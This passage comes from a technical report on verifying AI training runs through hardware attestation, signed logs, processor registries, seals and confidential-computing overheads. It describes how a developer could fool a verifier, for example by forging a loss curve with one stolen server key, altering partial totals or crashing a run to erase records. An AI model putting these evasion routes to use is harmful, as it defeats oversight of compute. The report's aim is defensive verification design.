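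The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, and the verifier's software will then reject it. Baker and colleagues point out that theft therefore need not create a permanent weakness. But somebody has to discover the theft, and revocation doesn't show which older records are honest. Suppose a developer steals a key in March and the manufacturer revokes it in September. If the verifier received a signed hash of the log every day, the hashes that arrived before March are still good evidence. If the verifier received nothing until the developer handed over the whole log in September, the developer could have used the stolen key to forge the February entries in August. A verifier should therefore collect signed hashes throughout the run, even if it plans to examine the log later.

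The manufacturer is a useful third party for a domestic regulator. NVIDIA has little to gain from certifying a fake chip for one customer, and the government can investigate the company if it suspects collusion.

Trusting the signing keys is harder for rival states. If China relied on Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures to check an American developer, it would have to assume that the US government couldn't pressure either company into certifying a fake chip or signing firmware that reports false data. The United States would face the same difficulty with Chinese chips. This deception wouldn't require theft or tampering, so inspecting the data centre wouldn't reveal it.

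Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's authority to approve firmware and giving it to the verifier. The developer's government might then worry about spying, so joint approval seems more realistic. The two sides could also produce the reference values together by simulating a correct start-up in an environment that keeps the developer's code private.

Inspectors would still need to know that the chip has no backdoor. They can strip a sample chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the declared design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so to save time, inspectors could examine different layers on separate copies of the chip, or look only at the part that handles security. The manufacturer would have to disclose that part of the design, and the inspectors would have to check the design itself for backdoors. This might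 be worthwhile for a treaty but would be excessive for most domestic regulation.

### Safeguards and their status

| Safeguard | Status in December 2026 | Needs new hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | In use at Google Cloud and some blockchain services | No |
| Proof of location from a TPM | Blockchain services are adopting it | No |
| Proof of location from signal delay | Near-term, in Ansari's rating | No |
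| Binding GPU to CPU | An inventory is possible now; the encrypted link needs compatible parts | Only for the link |
| Tamper-evident enclosures with random inspection | Inspection is possible now; strong enclosures need research | Yes, the enclosures |
| Randomised memory encryption for large servers | Research | Yes, new processors |
| Timing fingerprints of GPUs | Tested on five GPUs | No |

A list of approved processors prevents a developer from using a key taken from a chip on a workbench, unless that chip is on the list. Google's list is public. According to Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, the verifier takes the processor's identity number from the Intel certificate that accompanies a TDX report, then checks Google's registry to see whether the processor belongs to Google.

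zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, describes the alliance's public registry, which links processors at more than one cloud provider to the facilities where they run. Several members check and sign each entry, and nobody can delete one. This kind of registry suits a developer that rents its servers, but not one that owns them, as Google does when it trains its own models. For a developer's own data centre, the verifier would have to compile the registry itself and make sure that nobody removed a processor and brought it back.

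A stolen key works anywhere, so a verifier may want evidence of where the signing machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and Carle, 2025) combines a confidential virtual machine's report with evidence from a TPM in the same server. The verifier accepts the two only if both come from the same chassis, so the check fails if a developer relays requests to another machine or mixes evidence from two machines. The paper proves that the design works in a formal model where the attacker controls all the host's software.

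Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the design depends on two roots of trust, one from the chip manufacturer and one from the data-centre operator. Intel has announced a similar feature, Platform Ownership Endorsement. Both require someone to vouch for the building that houses the machines. If the developer is also the operator, the party being verified controls the second root, and the verifier would need a third party or its own staff to vouch for the building instead.

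Signal delay avoids this because no message can travel faster than light. If a reply takes time *t* to come back from a chip, the chip is at most

*r* = ½ × *t* × *v*

away, where *v* is the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second. A reply in 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 kilometres. A developer can add delay but can't remove it, so it can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen reference servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. This could confirm that a chip is in the right region but not that its server is intact.

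**Enclosures and random inspection.** Ansari argues for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware. Tamper evidence is roughly the standard for nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues would put seals or cameras around the equipment and regularly inspect a random sample. As in nuclear arms control, the developer's representatives would accompany the inspectors to make sure they didn't steal anything.

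Suppose a developer has 10,000 sealed servers and has opened 100 of them. If inspectors always recognise tampering, inspecting 300 servers at random gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was opened. If the developer has opened only one server, the chance of finding it is 3%.

Seals also can't reveal a key theft that happened before sealing. The identity keys in NVIDIA's current GPUs are permanent, so the chips can't solve this by creating new ones after their servers are sealed. The verifier would instead need something like Shavit's directory to know where each chip had been since it left the factory.

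**Randomised memory encryption.** Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues call this a fundamental problem. Intel's earlier memory encryption for desktops didn't have this problem, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on servers. NVIDIA already randomises the encryption of data sent between the CPU and the GPU by changing one of the inputs with every message.

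Doing the same for a large server's memory takes extra storage and may slow it down. *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels* (Peters, Alich and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier countermeasures as narrow and as failing to address the root cause. Intel suggests that programs themselves add random values to sensitive data, which could help a small logging agent but would be awkward for a whole training stack. A hardware solution would remove one important weakness, but it wouldn't protect the processor from every physical attack.

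Small physical differences between chips could identify a GPU without a secret key. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (June 2026) measured how long each processing unit on a GPU took to reach different parts of its memory. On an RTX 5090, the pattern stayed almost constant through six hours of heavy use, and a classifier distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. They also used signal delay to place a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rule out all 11 false locations they tried.

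The RTX comparison involved two different products, so it doesn't show that the method can distinguish two B200s. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier research suggesting that GPUs of the same model differ. They acknowledge that the method isn't tamper-proof and works best with a cooperative host. A developer that controls the software might return a saved fingerprint instead of a fresh one. The method seems more useful to inspectors, who could run their own program during a visit to check that nobody had swapped the GPUs.

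### One forged machine or thousands

The cost of equipment won't deter a large developer. It could reuse a $1,000 set across servers, and even buying a separate set for each of 10,000 servers would cost $10 million, a tenth of the $100 million budget for a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. The developer would have to open thousands of servers without leaving traces, match each forged report to the right processor, GPUs and location, and make the log agree with any outside measurements of power and network traffic. Its technicians would also have to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews for this reason. They consider both relatively simple to set up, although their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about the forgery and how loyal they were.

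This argument is convincing only if the developer has to forge readings from thousands of machines. For GPU utilisation it probably does, because every server signs its own readings. But the developer may need only one server's key to forge a loss curve, if that server averages the loss for the whole run and signs the result. Random inspections would probably miss that server. The verifier can make this forgery harder by watching the server constantly or by requiring many servers to sign the values that go into the average.

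On present evidence, a hardware signature deserves considerable weight when the developer rents its machines from an independent cloud company that uses an approved-processor list, and much less when the developer owns the machines and nobody inspects them. It is uncertain how much weight a signature deserves when the developer owns the machines but they are subject to seals, an inventory and surprise visits, because nobody has published a test of such a system at scale.

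A realistic test would give an attacking team full control of about 1,000 servers protected by seals, cameras and a list of approved processors and GPUs. The team would have a few months to produce a false log of a real training run, while inspectors made random visits. The organisers would run the test once with a single server signing the loss and once with all of them signing, and record how many servers the team opened, how many people it needed, and whether the inspectors noticed. If the team succeeded undetected both times, developers' own machines would be a poor place to keep the keys. If it succeeded only when a single server signed, the verifier would have good reason to insist on many signatures.

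## Whether signing works across a training cluster

Collecting signatures from many machines makes a loss curve harder to forge, but the verifier must then check thousands of machines. Signing adds very little overhead, even on a large cluster. Running every server in protected mode, meaning a confidential virtual machine with GPUs in confidential-computing mode, adds much more, and the available measurements of ordinary distributed training cover only a single server.

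### How a cluster arrives at one loss value

A frontier model is too big for one GPU. The developer spreads each copy of the model over many GPUs and trains many copies at once on different data. If copy *k* processes *N*(*k*) tokens and the errors on them add up to *S*(*k*), the logged loss is

loss = [*S*(1) + *S*(2) + ... + *S*(*K*)] / [*N*(1) + *N*(2) + ... + *N*(*K*)].

Training software can compute these sums with an all-reduce, the operation that combines the gradients. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common ring version for gradients. Each of *n* GPUs divides its numbers into *n* chunks. For *n* − 1 rounds, each GPU passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values. The finished totals then travel round the ring for another *n* − 1 rounds, until every GPU has all of them. A loss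 value is too small to need chunks, but its partial total can pass through many machines in the same way.

Any of those machines could subtract from the partial total while its local loss looked normal. Each copy's *S* and *N* therefore need a signature before they enter the sum, so that the verifier can do the addition itself.

Suppose a cluster has 16,384 GPUs in servers of eight and trains 128 copies of a model, each on 128 GPUs. The true average loss is 2.314, and the developer wants to log 2.214. If only one server signs the average, the developer needs only one stolen key to log the false loss. If every copy signs its own loss, and the verifier rejects any copy whose loss is more than 0.5 below the true average, the developer has to falsify the losses of at least 26 copies. With a smaller model that fit on one server, there would be 2,048 copies, and the developer would have to falsify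 the losses of at least 410.

The signed figures also depend on the equipment that carries data between GPUs. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), GPUs in the same server typically communicate over NVLink. Data moves between servers over an InfiniBand or Ethernet network. These transfers commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between machines' memories with little work for the CPUs.

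| Part | Role | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Runs the training script and logging agent, and controls the GPUs | 2,048 |
| GPU | Calculates part of the loss | 16,384 |
| NVLink switch | Connects the GPUs in a server | 8,192 on Hopper, at four per server |
| Network card | Connects a server to the network | 16,384 if each GPU has its own |
| Network switch | Connects the servers | Depends on the network |

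The verifier doesn't have to trust all of these. If both ends encrypt and authenticate their traffic, a compromised card or switch can delay or drop a number but can't change it unnoticed. The verifier does have to trust any switch that adds numbers together on the way, because that switch needs them unencrypted.

The loss figures are only a few bytes per copy, so the logging agents could exchange them over an ordinary authenticated connection between the hosts, whatever route the gradients take.

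### Reports, records and restarts

Before training starts, the verifier needs 2,048 host reports and 16,384 GPU reports. Intel's service accepts eight GPU reports per request, so one request per server is enough. Intel warns that NVIDIA may throttle requests without an NVIDIA service key, and recommends that clients be ready to retry. A cluster that sends 2,048 requests at once should probably use a key and be ready to retry.

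During training, a server's record for one step might contain:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Step number | 8 |
| Total error and token count | 16 |
| Learning rate | 8 |
| Utilisation of eight GPUs | 32 |
| Hash of the previous record | 32 |
| Signature | 64 |
| Total | 160 |

The 2,048 servers together produce about 328 kilobytes per step, or 164 gigabytes over 500,000 steps. For comparison, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

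During the run, the verifier only needs to receive and store one hash per step, while the developer keeps the records. The agents can produce this hash by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one remains, which takes 11 rounds for 2,048 records. If the verifier later asks for one server's record, the developer supplies it with 11 other hashes (352 bytes), which the verifier uses to check that the record was included in the stored hash.

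The servers sign at the same time, so a larger cluster doesn't make signing slower. Duddu and colleagues measured at most 5 milliseconds per signature, which is 0.03% of a 15.8-second training step. The agent can also sign while the GPUs run the next step.

Attestation takes longer, about a second in tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, but happens less often. Asking every machine for a new report once an hour would produce about five reports a second. That seems excessive, because a host's launch measurement doesn't change while the host is running, and GPU firmware can't change until the next reset. It makes more sense to require new reports after a restart, reset or replacement, and to check at a random time each day that the same machines are still there.

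Failures are frequent on a cluster of this size even if each server is reliable. If a server fails on average once every 256 days, the cluster has eight failures a day. A replacement server needs one new host report and eight new GPU reports, so eight replacements need 72. The other servers can usually keep their virtual machines running, with their signing keys in memory, while the training program goes back to the last checkpoint. Rebooting the whole cluster after each failure would instead require 147,456 reports a day.

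When a server fails, all the GPUs may have to wait while the replacement server proves its identity. If each failure caused a one-minute wait, the cluster would lose about 0.6% of its time. The developer could avoid most of this loss by having spare servers attested in advance, but the verifier would then want to know what the spares were doing before they joined the training run.

### What protected mode costs

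Two companies that work on confidential AI published training measurements in the summer of 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compared the same server with protection on and off, using in-house models. Verma and Drean (2026) fine-tuned two public models for *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* They reported lost throughput, which the table converts into extra time for the same work.

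| Model and method | GPUs | Extra time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 13% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* |
| The same model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 24% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 11% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* |
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200s | 22% | Verma and Drean |
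| Gemma 4 31B, low-rank fine-tuning | 8 H200s | 48% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300s | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, low-rank fine-tuning | 8 B300s | 42% | Verma and Drean |

In the first test, protection increased the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The extra 1.85 seconds is 370 times as long as the slowest signature Duddu and colleagues measured. A developer who signs on the host without protected mode adds only the time needed to sign.

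Low-rank fine-tuning slows down the most because it does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination. Frontier training is more like full fine-tuning in this respect. If training takes 11% to 27% longer, 16,384 protected GPUs would do the work of roughly 14,800 to 12,900 unprotected ones. The range is uncertain because Verma and Drean made only one run in each mode and the two companies used different software and models.

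The studies also disagree about the cause of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* attributes all of it to encrypted communication between GPUs. Its raw figures show all-reduce bandwidth falling 16%, from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, although the paper gives the drop as 10%. But Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs also took about 10 microseconds longer on Hopper, where NVLink is unencrypted. They suspect a fixed set-up delay in NVIDIA's firmware, which faster encryption wouldn't remove.

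Protection can also change what the metrics mean. In the B200 tests, GPU utilisation was the same with and without protection, even though protected training was slower. The unprotected GPUs drew more power because they spent less time waiting for data. A verifier that uses power readings to check a log would therefore need a separate baseline for protected GPUs.

Lee and colleagues found much larger slowdowns. With four GPUs, protected training took 8.7 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for protecting several GPUs together, so Lee and colleagues imitated that protection with their own encryption programs. They also trained GPT-2 with a batch of one example per GPU, which left little computation to overlap with communication. Sending gradients in fewer, larger pieces cut the GPT-2 XL slowdown to about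 threefold. The results are a useful warning about small messages, but they don't measure the slowdown from NVIDIA's actual protected mode.

NVIDIA's figure of up to 98% of unprotected performance isn't a good guide either, because NVIDIA measured inference.

None of these tests included traffic between servers, which could slow training the most. Normally a network card reads GPU memory directly. Protected mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. The encrypted path between a GPU and its CPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second, compared with 50 for a 400-gigabit network link. If each GPU had to send 10 gigabytes per step, the slower path would take 1 second instead of 0.2. The developer could offset some of that delay by running computation during the transfer, but nobody can tell how much without a test.

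The remedy is to bring the network card inside the virtual machine's protection along with the GPU, as the TDISP standard allows. Linux gained initial support for encrypted links and device authentication in February 2026, but according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver 590 still sent data through staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

A developer that won't accept the slowdown could leave the main cluster unprotected and run the approved metric module on a few protected servers, with a small fraction of the overhead. The verifier would then need replay or outside evidence to check what happened between checkpoints.

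### Protection between GPUs, from Hopper to Rubin

On Hopper, NVIDIA's multi-GPU option is Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight GPUs and four NVLink switches to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA says attestation covers the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. The verifier has to trust the switches, and someone who could tap the NVLink connections might read or alter the data.

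Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. Its switches no longer need to be trusted, but they can't add encrypted numbers. Verma and Drean explain that in protected mode the GPUs have to do this addition, which slows down the all-reduce.

This protection arrived some time after the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported protected mode on eight Hopper GPUs together but on only one Blackwell GPU at a time. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with driver 590.

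Rubin is meant to protect a whole rack. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The cluster in the example would need 228 of these racks instead of 2,048 servers. If each rack could present a single report, the verifier would have far fewer machines to track, but traffic between racks would still need protection.

| Generation | Protected unit | NVLink traffic | Status in December 2026 |
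|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted | Shipping |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Shipping on the B200; tested on the B300 |
| Rubin | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Rack in production; availability of protected mode unclear |

Customers may not yet be able to attest NVIDIA's Rubin rack as one system, although NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for confidential containers includes Hopper and B200 servers, but no Rubin racks or racks that combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. Developers who train on those racks may have no protected mode to turn on.

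In a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA presented a way to extend protection across several machines. They said that attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches together is a challenge. One open problem they listed is how to bind separate parts into one system so that nobody can relay a report from elsewhere or substitute a part. A verifier of training logs needs a solution because a developer who owns the machines can do both.

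NVIDIA now also offers "confidential bare-metal" to AI labs, which would operate and verify the machines themselves. This protects a lab from its data-centre provider. An outside verifier would still have to obtain and check the reports independently of the lab.

### Attesting the network

NVIDIA supports attestation on its ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 network cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch. For a training log, the main benefit is evidence that a card runs known firmware and that nobody has swapped the card for one that alters data. This evidence is most useful when the traffic isn't encrypted, such as when a card reads directly from an unprotected GPU's memory. Attesting one card per GPU would add 16,384 reports to the example.

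NVIDIA's list contains no InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. That matters little if the servers encrypt their traffic, but a network switch that added up gradients or losses would be an unattested part of the calculation.

Network attestation doesn't record which messages a card carried, so it can't replace the network anchor proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

### Failed parts and false alarms

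A strict verifier might reject a run if any machine failed attestation. On a large cluster, honest developers would then have runs rejected because of false alarms. If each GPU had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm at each daily check, 16,384 GPUs would produce about 15 false alarms in 90 days.

The memory repairs that can make Hopper GPUs fail attestation on older drivers are one source of such alarms. Because NVIDIA lists the five affected driver versions, the verifier can test whether a repair explains a failure:

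1. Save the failed report and identify the measurements that don't match.
2. Compare the GPU's identity with the inventory, and ask for the repair record.
3. Have the developer install a newer driver and attest the GPU again.
4. Treat the server's records since its last good report as provisional until the GPU passes, and inspect the GPU if it fails again.

If step 3 passes, the repair is a plausible explanation, but the pass can't prove which firmware ran before the update. The saved report shows whether anything else was different.

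Other faults can be harder to recognise. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that one firmware version for Hopper servers can make a GPU disappear during start-up in Protected PCIe mode. Because this mode requires every GPU in a server to take part, one missing GPU can make all eight unusable. In the B200 tests, a protected GPU could also be left in a bad state after a job, showing 100% utilisation while running more slowly and using more power until it was rebooted. A log could therefore contain a wrong utilisation figure with a valid signature, even if nobody had tampered with it.

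### Gaps in the log

If a run crashes at step 12,340 and restarts from a checkpoint at step 12,000, the log will contain steps 12,001 to 12,340 twice. The developer should keep both versions, because otherwise it could deliberately crash a run to remove an embarrassing spike from the log. If the verifier has been collecting hashes during the run, it will notice if the first version disappears.

When records are missing, the verifier should mark those steps as unverified rather than interpolate between the values on either side. It can then compare the weights before and after the gap. If they are the same, the developer didn't train this model during the gap, though it may have used the GPUs for something else. If they differ, the developer has to supply the data and settings so that the verifier can replay at least some of the missing steps.

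The response should depend on how much computing the gap could hide.

| Gap | GPU-hours | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| One server for an hour | 8 | Accept a fault report |
| One server for 30 days | 5,760 | Inspect the server and its repair history |
| The whole cluster for six hours | 98,304 | Check power and network records, and replay missing steps |

The last gap exceeds 87,600 GPU-hours, or ten H100-years, which is Shavit's figure for a run the size of GPT-3. On a cluster this big, even a 1% allowance over 90 days is about 354,000 GPU-hours, enough for four such runs. The two sides should agree on a limit in GPU-hours before training begins, and count the total of many small gaps against it.

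### What a trial should report

A convincing trial would need at least 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers and several weeks of training, so that real parts failed and traffic crossed a real network. The organisers would train the same model in four ways: with neither signing nor protected mode, with each one alone, and with both. They would publish the model, hardware, network and driver versions, along with:

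- the time per step in each case, with traffic between servers measured separately;
- the time lost to attestation after each restart;
- the number of failed reports, and how many turned out to be false alarms;
- the share of GPU-hours that the signed records covered, and the longest gap.

A separate team would also try to cheat during the run by changing a partial total on one server, swapping in an undeclared GPU, and deleting records after a crash. The organisers would report how many of these attempts the verifier caught and how long it took to catch each one.
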